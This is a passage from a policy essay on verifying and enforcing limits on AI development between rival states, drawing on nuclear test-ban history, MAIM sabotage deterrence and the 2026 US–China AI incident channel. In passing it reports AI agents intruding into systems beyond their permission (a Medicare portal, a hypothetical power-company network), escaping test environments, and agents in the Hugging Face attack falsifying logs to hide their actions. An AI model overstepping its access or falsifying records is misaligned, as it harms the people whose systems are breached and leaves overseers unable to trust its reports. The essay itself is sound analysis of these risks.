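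These doubts led negotiators to argue over the number of inspections. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew the offer in 1961. In December 1962 Khrushchev told President Kennedy that he could accept two or three, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had proposed two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that no interpreter was present.

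In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. Two months later, according to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, it suggested 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev refused to allow any. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

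Neither three nor seven was a scientific finding. A note published with Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) quotes Khrushchev's reply that inspection "is not necessary" and that he had offered a quota only to reach agreement. The American figure came from bargaining too. In 1960 US officials had wanted to inspect about 30 per cent of unidentified tremors, which they took to mean 20 a year, so they were expecting about 67. If one of the 67 was a secret test and inspectors chose at random, they would have had these chances of visiting the right place:

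- with 20 inspections, 30 per cent
- with seven, 10 per cent
- with three, 4 per cent

Real inspectors would have done better than this by starting with the most suspicious tremors. But by the 1960 estimate, neither side's final number of inspections gave much chance of catching a single test.

But the estimates of ambiguous earthquakes were far too high. They had put the number in the Soviet Union and China that would look like five-kiloton explosions at 100 to 500 a year, but by the early 1970s seismologists had found that it was close to zero. Three inspections would therefore have been more than enough for tests of that size, unless the tester muffled them. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the planned network. By then the nuclear powers were regularly testing underground,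 and they conducted more than 1,500 such tests in three decades.

### How both sides used the doubt

Nancy Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) studies the test-ban negotiations from 1945 to the Reagan years. It finds that states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the limit and think they can check it without too great a burden. Players who don't want the limit add to the real difficulties of checking it.

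Daley, drawing on Gallagher's history, uses muffled explosions as his example. Muffling was possible, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the size of the cavity a state could dig unnoticed, and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that these conditions would favour the cheat, and considered any remaining chance of evasion enough to reject a ban. Supporters emphasised how hard cheating would be and how much a state would suffer if caught.

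Some of the numbers in this debate were poor. A study sponsored by the US Defense Department in 1960 put the cost of 21 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union at between $1 billion and $5 billion. The estimate included large airfields and the hire of icebreakers, and officials dismissed it within weeks. Supporters could be careless too. In 1963, the Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections, because it had asked for only seven. That request was a bargaining position, so it did not show how many inspections a treaty needed.

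*The politics of verification* (1993), an article about later talks on limiting tests, goes further than Gallagher. It argues that the main obstacle was always the unwillingness of several US administrations to consider giving up testing, not the feasibility of verification. The Reagan administration's position in the 1980s lends this some support. It said that a complete ban wasn't a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. The argument is less convincing for 1963, when Kennedy told his envoy to seek the most comprehensive ban he could get and it was Khrushchev who ended the discussion of inspections.

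Better instruments haven't ended the argument, because people also disagree about whether the tests that escape detection matter. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, quotes a former head of an American weapons laboratory who warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if other countries tested just below the level that monitors could detect. Someone who thinks weapons designers learn little from such tests can accept the same detection limit and still support a ban. In a 1985 book for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Allan Krass concluded that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that states have to negotiate it for each agreement.

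The same arguments would arise over a limit on training compute. Negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to find, and how quickly. Daley recommends that scientists from both countries test the monitoring methods together before their governments commit to positions. The scientists would agree in advance on the methods of cheating to test, and would publish the margins of error. He points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed much of the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group's work took two decades, and an AI version would have to work much faster.

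Joint tests could also show whether a limit has the same effect in both countries. In 1960 the negotiators discussed banning underground tests that produced tremors above magnitude 4.75, which American experts thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. That magnitude later turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site, so the limit would have held Soviet tests there to a quarter of the yield allowed in Nevada. A limit in FLOP could be just as uneven if one country's laboratories got much more capability from each operation.

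### What a detection rate means to a rival

American officials have traditionally judged verification by the Baker–Nitze test. Ford (2011), in *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, explains that the test doesn't require certainty, only that a state can detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond. When each superpower had some 30,000 warheads, it could miss quite a few without much danger, whereas missing even a handful could be disastrous under a ban on all nuclear weapons. A limit on AI training would be closer to the total ban if a single prohibited run could produce a decisive advantage, and closer to the Cold War limits if the run would gain a state only a few months.

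Suppose a monitor has a 30 per cent chance each month of catching a prohibited training run that lasts three months. The chance of missing it in all three months is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent, so the monitor catches it about 66 per cent of the time.

That might be enough to deter a cautious government, but a nervous rival would notice that one attempt in three succeeds. The figure assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching the run each month. If the monitor misses the run in the first month because it doesn't know about the building, it will probably miss it in the second and third months for the same reason, and the overall chance stays near 30 per cent. The chance also depends on how long the run lasts. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes more than nine months on 10,000 chips, which raises the chance of catching it to about 96 per cent, but only 29 days on 100,000 chips, which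 gives the monitor a single month's chance.

False alarms do a different kind of damage. If each of 500 declared sites has a 1 per cent chance a month of wrongly looking suspicious, the monitor can expect five false alarms a month, or 60 a year. Even if one of the sites is cheating, only about one alarm in 18 will be genuine.

The inspected state would have to answer dozens of mistaken accusations a year and might come to see them as excuses for spying. After dozens of innocent explanations, its rival would still have to decide whether to believe the next one. If the agreement allowed seven inspections a year, the monitor would use them up in about six weeks.

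Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more violations through. Adding a second, independent check usually works better. If that check clears 90 per cent of innocent sites and wrongly clears 10 per cent of guilty ones, false alarms fall to one every two months, while the chance of catching the three-month run falls only from 66 to 61 per cent. However, the second check probably requires closer access to the site, which brings a risk of espionage.

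Someone also has to decide when an alarm justifies an inspection. Under the 1996 test-ban treaty, which hasn't entered into force, a state that wants an inspection would have to persuade 30 of the 51 members of an executive council, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). The state might have to reveal sensitive intelligence to persuade them, and could face costs if the council refused. Such a rule discourages frivolous accusations, but it gives a well-connected violator a chance to block the inspection.

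### Catching a violation in time

A monitor that discovers a prohibited training run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it. Some arms-control violations have been undone. The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and later corrected this. But a government that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a portable drive, and nobody could prove that it hadn't.

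So the speed of the response matters as much as the chance of detection. Suppose the monitor in the example reports at the end of each month. It has a 30 per cent chance of catching the three-month run in the first report, and a 21 per cent chance of missing it then but catching it in the second. The third report comes as the run finishes.

| Time needed to stop the run after a report | Chance of stopping it before it finishes |
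|---|---|
| Two weeks | 51% |
| Six weeks | 30% |
| Ten weeks | 0% |

A monitor that catches two-thirds of violations may therefore prevent half of them or none. International bodies have often needed far longer than ten weeks. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but the agreement limiting its programme came 13 years later. Daley wants chips to report during a run and wants a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, but even with both, someone has to be able to make the violator stop.

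### What other inspectors have found

Past nuclear, chemical and biological agreements give some idea of how states behave after a breach. The table draws mainly on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

| Agreement | What inspectors could do | Breach | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks declared nuclear material and can investigate suspect sites | Iran's secret nuclear work | An Iranian opposition group exposed it | IAEA inspections, UN sanctions, then the 2015 agreement |
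| Chemical Weapons Convention | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons makes routine visits and can inspect at short notice | Syria's use of chemical weapons | The attacks themselves | Syria lost some of its rights as a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | A secret Soviet weapons programme | Defectors | States still haven't created an inspectorate |
| New START | The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear bases | Russia's refusal of inspections | Russia refused openly | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

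Inspectors did not uncover the Iranian or the Soviet programme. For decades the IAEA concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed others. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recounts that Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and that governments then strengthened inspections considerably. He finds no known major failures in the strongest systems that states have used widely for nuclear weapons. That is encouraging, but those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and the record would not include undiscovered violations.

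Baker also points out that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. He recommends that states start with an incomplete system for AI and give it the legal authority to expand once they have the political will. That could avoid a long argument over what counts as adequate. It is also a gamble. Nuclear inspections improved before Iraq finished its bomb, but the AI failure that creates the political will might be the one that matters most.

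A powerful state can also stop cooperating for reasons unrelated to the agreement itself. Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022, and when it suspended its participation six months later, President Vladimir Putin's main reason was Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but each had lost much of its ability to check the other's compliance. A dispute over Taiwan or trade could similarly disrupt an AI agreement that was working well.

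Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms-control agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He says Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement when the United States left it. In an AI agreement, China might reasonably worry less about secret American violations than about an American president who reads two years of Chinese data and then withdraws. Better detection wouldn't address that worry, but a long notice period for withdrawal might, if monitoring continued until the period ended.

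### Penalties

Daley suggests penalties that start small, such as extra inspections, and go up to suspending the two countries' access to each other's markets. States would agree in advance on which breaches were serious.

How large a penalty must be depends on whether the violator gets to keep the model. Let *G* be what a state gains from a successful prohibited run and *L* what it loses if caught. With a 66 per cent chance of detection:

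- If detection stops the run, cheating pays when 0.34*G* > 0.66*L*, so a penalty just over half the size of the gain is enough to deter it.
- If detection comes too late, the state gains *G* either way, and cheating pays when *G* > 0.66*L*. The penalty must then be about one and a half times the gain.

Late detection therefore nearly triples the penalty needed to deter a breach. A government that expects AI to determine which country leads the world may not be deterred by any loss of trade.

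A state could penalize a violator by cutting off the chips the violator needs, but only if the state still supplies them. The United States already withholds its best chips from China. It could threaten to stop selling China the H200, but few Chinese companies have ordered it. If the United States were the violator, China could threaten to restrict mineral exports again. Either penalty would also hurt exporters in the country that imposed it.

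Automatic penalties, which are meant to make punishment certain, can discourage governments from admitting that a violation took place. Ford, who worked on verification in the State Department, cites American laws that required sanctions on foreign suppliers of missile technology. President Bill Clinton said in 1998 that such a law put "enormous pressure" on the executive branch to "fudge" its evaluation of the facts. For several years his administration avoided concluding that China had sent M-11 missiles to Pakistan. Ford had lost a bureaucratic dispute over how strictly to verify North Korea's promises, but Clinton's admission supports his argument. Small penalties are easier to impose, so a government that has them as an option has less reason to avoid finding a violation.

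### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might instead threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack first without suffering nuclear retaliation. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* sets out the reasoning:

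1. A state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, will either keep control of it or lose control.
2. If it keeps control, it can undermine its rivals' security. If it loses control, every state is in danger.
3. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, for example with cyberattacks.
4. A state that expects sabotage may decide not to try.

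Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be fairly easy, and that the great powers already face this threat, with or without a treaty. If so, sabotage would have two advantages over penalties. A state could carry it out without an international body's approval, and it would stop the model from being finished.

Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists several objections from critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. States may not be able to see how far a rival's project has got, nobody has agreed on what would justify an attack, and an attack could escalate into a war. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to act on a guess about what a model will soon be able to do. A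 forum post, *Superintelligence Strategy A Pragmatic Path to Doom*, adds that the strategy dismisses a pause as "aspirational, but not viable" and would itself lead to a "Hot War".

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unassailable advantage. On this view, sabotage is already a danger, and governments should adopt measures to make the situation more stable. Supporters also say the threat of sabotage could lead rivals to cooperate and accept verification.

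This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger of sabotage, but it does less to answer the objection about observability. In the example with 500 sites, 17 of every 18 alarms came from innocent data centres. A government could investigate before acting, but the run might finish first, so the threat works best for a state willing to attack on weak evidence. Hidden projects are also the hardest to sabotage, which gives a state that fears attack a reason to hide or bury its data centres.

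Basing an agreement on the threat of attack would make monitoring harder. An agreement on compute requires each state to declare where its chips are, and a saboteur could use the same list to choose targets. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, but they had not based their agreements on a threat to attack those bases in peacetime.

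## Exchanging warnings and safety knowledge

Rival governments can reduce some of the dangers of AI without limiting what either builds. They can warn each other about accidents, agree on what terms such as "incident" and "loss of control" mean, compare ways of testing models, and share safety research. None of this needs inspectors or penalties, because neither side has promised to limit its AI development.

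Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer on its own, and the agent breaks into the network of a Chinese power company. Engineers there see an intrusion from American servers and could take it for an attack. A warning from the US government might persuade the Chinese government that it was an accident. Whether the US owes China a warning depends on what the two governments have agreed counts as a serious incident. Other laboratories could use a shared test to find out whether their own agents would do the same, and safety research might show them how to prevent it.

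### Which safety work rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues judge joint safety work by four dangers:

- It could make the most capable AI systems more capable still.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the state that shares.
- It could reveal secrets, including secrets about things other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both will use.

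They then apply these tests to four kinds of work.

| Kind of work | How hard they think it is to share | Main dangers | What would reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification methods | Easier | Engineers may reveal details of their chips and data centres, and a partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance | Developing the methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws |
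| Written protocols and standards | Easier | States may bend a standard to suit their own companies | Writing down only what both sides already know |
| Shared computers and software | Harder | A partner could use them to build its own models, or tamper with them | Sharing general testing software, which reveals little |
| Methods of testing models | Harder | A technique that brings out a model's hidden abilities also makes the model more useful | Testing for false or biased answers instead of dangerous skills |

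Sharing methods for testing AI models can spread the dangerous skills they are meant to detect. To find out whether a model could help an attacker, a tester has to get the best possible performance out of it, and the techniques for doing so are useful to developers too. For example, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A state that explains how it drew a dangerous skill out of a model therefore shows others how to obtain it. Even the test questions alone would help a developer who wants the skill measure progress towards it.

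The ratings come from the researchers' own reasoning, and nobody has measured how much information leaks from projects like these. The categories are also broad. Developing a verification method together may be fairly safe, but using it in a rival's data centre brings back the risk of spying. One of the paper's suggested protocols is a common standard for protecting weights from theft. This poses a difficulty because, although both governments would like to keep criminals away from their laboratories' models, each may also want its spies to be able to steal the other's.

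Standards for reporting AI incidents are among the easier things for rival states to agree on. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries first agree on what an AI incident is, then on which incidents a company must report, to whom, and in how much detail. Each country could apply these standards through its own laws, without a joint project. Both sides could start from existing documents, since Western developers have published safety frameworks and a Chinese government think tank has released voluntary safety commitments that 17 companies signed.

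Unofficial meetings have begun some of the work of agreeing on terms. American and Chinese experts met in Dubai in November 2025, in a series that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) helps to run. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 people discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, and used specific scenarios to compare what each side means by "loss of control". Scenarios are useful because two people can agree on a definition and still disagree about whether a case fits it. For example, an agent that leaves its test environment but stays inside the company's network has escaped control in one sense, though it has harmed nobody outside.

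### Easier to agree than limits, but weaker

Two rival states benefit about equally from avoiding a war that neither wants, so even a government that cares a lot about its lead in AI can agree to exchange warnings.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the current US–China plans as confidence-building measures. The plans wouldn't slow research in either country or change the balance of power between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. These limits make the plans easy to accept, but they are also the best reason not to expect too much from them.

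Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September 2026 summit were perhaps already close to the most the two countries could agree on, according to VOA, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

A voluntary warning system also has a problem with incentives. Suppose an agent from state A breaks into a computer in state B. If B finds the intruder without help, there is a 10 per cent chance that it retaliates in a way that costs A 100, an expected loss of 10. If A warns B first, the chance of retaliation falls to 2 per cent, an expected loss of 2, but the admission costs A another 5 in embarrassment and lawsuits. With *d* as the chance that B finds the intruder by itself, A does better to warn when:

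10*d* > 2 + 5, or *d* > 0.7

A therefore reports the intrusions that B would probably have found anyway and keeps quiet about the rest. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any accident that is embarrassing to admit and hard to detect. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 until radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. An AI agent emits no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government would have a better chance of keeping an accident secret.

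A state may also refuse to use a communication channel during the kind of crisis it was set up for. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, who declined, although their ministries already had a telephone line.

A channel is still worth having, because it costs little to maintain and preventing even one serious misunderstanding would justify it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. But governments may treat talking as a substitute for acting. The Straits Times notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new safeguards at home because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Companies that don't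 have to look for accidents will find fewer of them, so their government will have fewer to report.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and the two sides seem to have had different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised discussion of risk. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change. American critics later complained that the United States had sent technical experts to discuss extreme dangers, while China had sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls.

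In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Bucknall and colleagues describe this as including a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the sentence Lonergan quotes from the American account covers only the decision to use a weapon. Either country could still let AI sort radar signals or rank a president's options. A person who controls the decision could still start a war by acting on a machine's false warning.

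Official contact on AI safety then stopped until 2026. In May that year, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Bessent called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. By July he was due to lead the American delegation, and China wanted technical rather than political discussions, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). If both reports are right, the two sides had partly swapped roles since Geneva, with the Treasury secretary leading for Washington and Beijing asking for technical talks.

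Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York just before Xi's state visit in September. Bessent said on 20 September that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He was thinking particularly of agents that nobody controls and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

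On 25 September the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, and on a separate channel for incidents. The next exchange of views was due by November.

Bessent described a slightly larger programme in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of the technology. Bucknall and colleagues consider this kind of work harder to share. The governments could avoid most of the danger by discussing how long a laboratory should test a model and who should approve its release, without sharing their tests for cyberattack skills. But they would then learn much less about whether the other side's models are safe.

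Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

The governments described these meetings differently, though the accounts don't directly contradict each other.

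| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| New York talks, September | A proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security | "Candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during talks on trade and the economy |
| Washington summit, September | A new dialogue on "super intelligence", a date for the next exchange, and a channel for incidents | The two countries can continue to discuss AI, jointly prevent its "misuse and abuse", and must keep it under human control |
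| Shenzhen meeting, November | People must always take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control |

The Chinese description of the New York talks comes from the state news agency Xinhua, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Chinese wording in the second row comes from the official account of the summit meeting that Lonergan quotes. Beijing later published a longer list of results, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments, not only Washington, confirmed the incident channel on 26 September. They also said they would speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

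Chinese officials may apply the phrase "misuse and abuse" to more cases than American officials would. Lonergan points out that China judges AI risks partly by their effect on the Communist Party's hold on power. On that view, a chatbot that spread criticism of the party could count as a security danger, while American officials would probably call the criticism free speech. The two governments would have to leave such cases out of any shared list of incidents, or not keep one.

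The November accounts differ more. Global Times (2026), relaying Xinhua's report, says Xi spoke about safety risks and human control in general, but doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the meeting contained the military understanding. Xi's general remark is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm it.

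Bessent's own wording also varied during the interview. AsiaOne quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions that SI makes", then to "major military actions" and finally to a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the other two might not. What a person has to do to be involved also matters, because an officer who approves 200 machine-chosen targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each.

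Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it act faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's advice unless their governments define clearly which decisions people must make. The public details of the Shenzhen understanding include no such definition. A rival also couldn't easily tell whether a person had approved an attack. For now, the understanding is better seen as a statement of intent by two leaders, which could become useful if their armed forces wrote rules to match.

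### How much of the channel exists

By early December neither government had published a procedure for the incident channel. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody knew which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The announcement also named no agencies to run it (Arab48, *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق*, 2026) and gave no starting date (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent still spoke of the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

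It is also unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Experts had expected it at or around the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting would advance the dialogue. The presidents discussed AI there, and the governments may regard that as the exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it. Practical details, such as which engineer answers calls from the other side, would still need a separate meeting because the presidents can't settle them in a conversation.

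Specialists have suggested what the missing rules might contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson would distinguish accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders told quickly if an incident affects control of nuclear weapons.

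The choice between Triolo's trigger and Chan's would greatly affect how many notices governments send and when. A rule based on access would cover many minor cases, so officials might stop reading the notices carefully. A rule based on harm would produce few notices, but each would come after the damage. A government that sees an intruder in a hospital's network also has to decide how to respond before it knows whether the hospital will shut down.

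### The Medicare portal

Such a channel would have to cope with delays in both discovering and reporting incidents, as a case in Australia shows. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it, depending on when in August it found out.

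China would probably have heard nothing through official channels. The incident channel didn't yet exist, and even under Triolo's trigger the United States would have had no duty to report, because the Australian government portal was in neither country. China would still have had good reason to want the information, since an agent that can enter that portal might be able to enter a Chinese one. A bilateral channel leaves out accidents in other countries unless the two governments decide to include them.

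If the channel had existed and the portal had belonged to a Chinese province, Washington still couldn't have warned Beijing before August, because OpenAI didn't yet know. Once it did, OpenAI would have had to tell some part of the US government. Triolo says both countries first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Without such a rule, the company decides when to report. An official would then have had to judge whether the case was serious enough to pass on. Under Chan's approach, an agent that merely looked at records might not have qualified.

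The person who sent the warning would matter too. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but a Treasury official reading out a company's summary couldn't answer a Chinese engineer's questions. Triolo suggests using technical staff from existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. They would need to say how and when the agent got in, what it copied and whether it was still active. How it got in is the most useful detail to the victim, but the flaw that let the agent in might also exist in American systems, and American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep that flaw secret and use it themselves.

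Whether Beijing would have believed that the intrusion was an accident depends heavily on timing. Say that Chinese officials begin by thinking an accident and a spying operation equally likely. They expect Washington to give an early warning after half of all real accidents, but after only 5 per cent of spying operations, since a spy has little reason to reveal an operation that nobody has noticed. If a warning arrives before they find the intruder, the chance that it was an accident is:

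0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 91 per cent

If they find the intruder first and have had no warning, it is:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95) = 34 per cent

Washington then explains that it was an accident. It would do so 90 per cent of the time if this were true, but a government caught spying might offer the same excuse 60 per cent of the time. The explanation raises the chance to only 44 per cent:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 44 per cent

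Under these assumptions, having a warning channel makes silence look suspicious. In a case like the Australian one, that suspicion would be unfair to Washington, because its silence would have been innocent for at least the first six weeks. A Chinese team that found the agent in July would have been more inclined to see it as an attack than if the two countries had never agreed to warn each other.

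The company's records of the agent's instructions and actions would be the best proof of an accident, but sharing them might reveal how the company trains its agents. Even an honest company could pass on false records. In the Hugging Face attack, according to VOA, the agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. American accusations of distillation, which China rejects, give each government further reason to doubt what the other says about its companies.

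These difficulties favour short, early notices. A message sent within a few days, saying only that an American agent had been in a certain system and that the company had stopped it, would be more believable than a full report three months later. But the company would have to discover the intrusion quickly, so better monitoring inside laboratories would improve the channel more than a faster telephone line would.

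The same incident would be harder to handle in the other direction. If an agent built on a Chinese open-weight model broke into an American hospital, the developer might not know that anyone was running it. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, and that publishing weights may not clearly count as such a service. The Chinese government could then truthfully say that it knew nothing. China has begun to deal with agents more directly. Its internet regulator warned on 1 September about models that bypass the barriers of their test environments. A technical committee has also issued a guide to using agents securely and drafted another on developing them, though neither is a mandatory standard.

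### Forums with more members

When two governments set up a channel between themselves, other countries have less say in it, even when the accidents happen to them. Those countries take part in AI safety mainly through bodies with wider membership that circulate research and compare tests.

The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and Australia. China didn't join. Because the members are mostly American allies and partners, they can cooperate more closely on testing than a forum that includes rivals. Smaller members contribute knowledge of languages and cultures that the large ones lack. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing a model properly in many languages requires people with this knowledge.

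China takes part in the International AI Safety Report, which surveys the evidence and is chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, supported the interim first edition in May 2024, but the United States declined to back the February 2026 edition. Bucknall and colleagues think surveys like this are a fairly safe form of cooperation because they collect research that is already published, although governments may try to influence the conclusions.

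The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is to report every year on what AI can do and what risks it brings. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments. American scientists can still contribute, but a government that rejects the panel is less likely to adopt its definitions, which makes the panel less useful as a source of common terms for the United States and China.

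None of these bodies can serve as an incident channel. A yearly report comes too late for a warning, and governments and companies won't send confidential details to a group with dozens of members. Public databases of AI incidents, including one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs, rely on news articles, so they couldn't have recorded the Medicare intrusion until someone made it public. By then, the portal's owner had already waited 12 weeks to hear about it.

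## Trading access for restraint

A government gives up little by sharing warnings and safety research, so it can share them without asking for much in return. Chips, computing power and access to the best models are far more valuable, so a state that has them could offer them to another state on condition that the recipient limits its own AI or lets inspectors see what it is doing.

Suppose the United States supplies computing power to Kenya. The deal is conditional sharing if Kenya accepts a restriction on its own AI, such as outside tests of any large model it trains, and knows that it will lose the computing power if it breaks the rule. If Kenya just pays for the computing power, the deal is an ordinary sale. If Kenya gets it free to improve its hospitals, the deal is aid. If the United States asks Kenya to keep Chinese equipment out of its networks, it is building an alliance against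 a rival. A single deal can combine several of these.

Many writers use a wider term, benefit sharing, for any deliberate effort to spread the gains from AI to other countries. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts this with the spread that markets produce anyway.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have tried conditional sharing with nuclear technology. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that states pool nuclear material and expertise for peaceful use under an international agency, which became the IAEA. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this offer into a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers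 promised to work towards disarmament.

Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is not the only reason, since bombs are expensive and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want them.

Some of the shared technology also helped weapons programmes. Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Pakistan, which received training and a Canadian power reactor, and Iran, which signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in 1957. They conclude that such arrangements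 spread dangerous technology to countries determined to turn it into weapons.

The Indian case supports them best. The link is weaker for Pakistan, whose first bombs relied mainly on enrichment technology stolen from a European company. India also never joined the treaty, and its reactor had no international inspectors. This may mean that a supplier should have inspections in place before it delivers anything.

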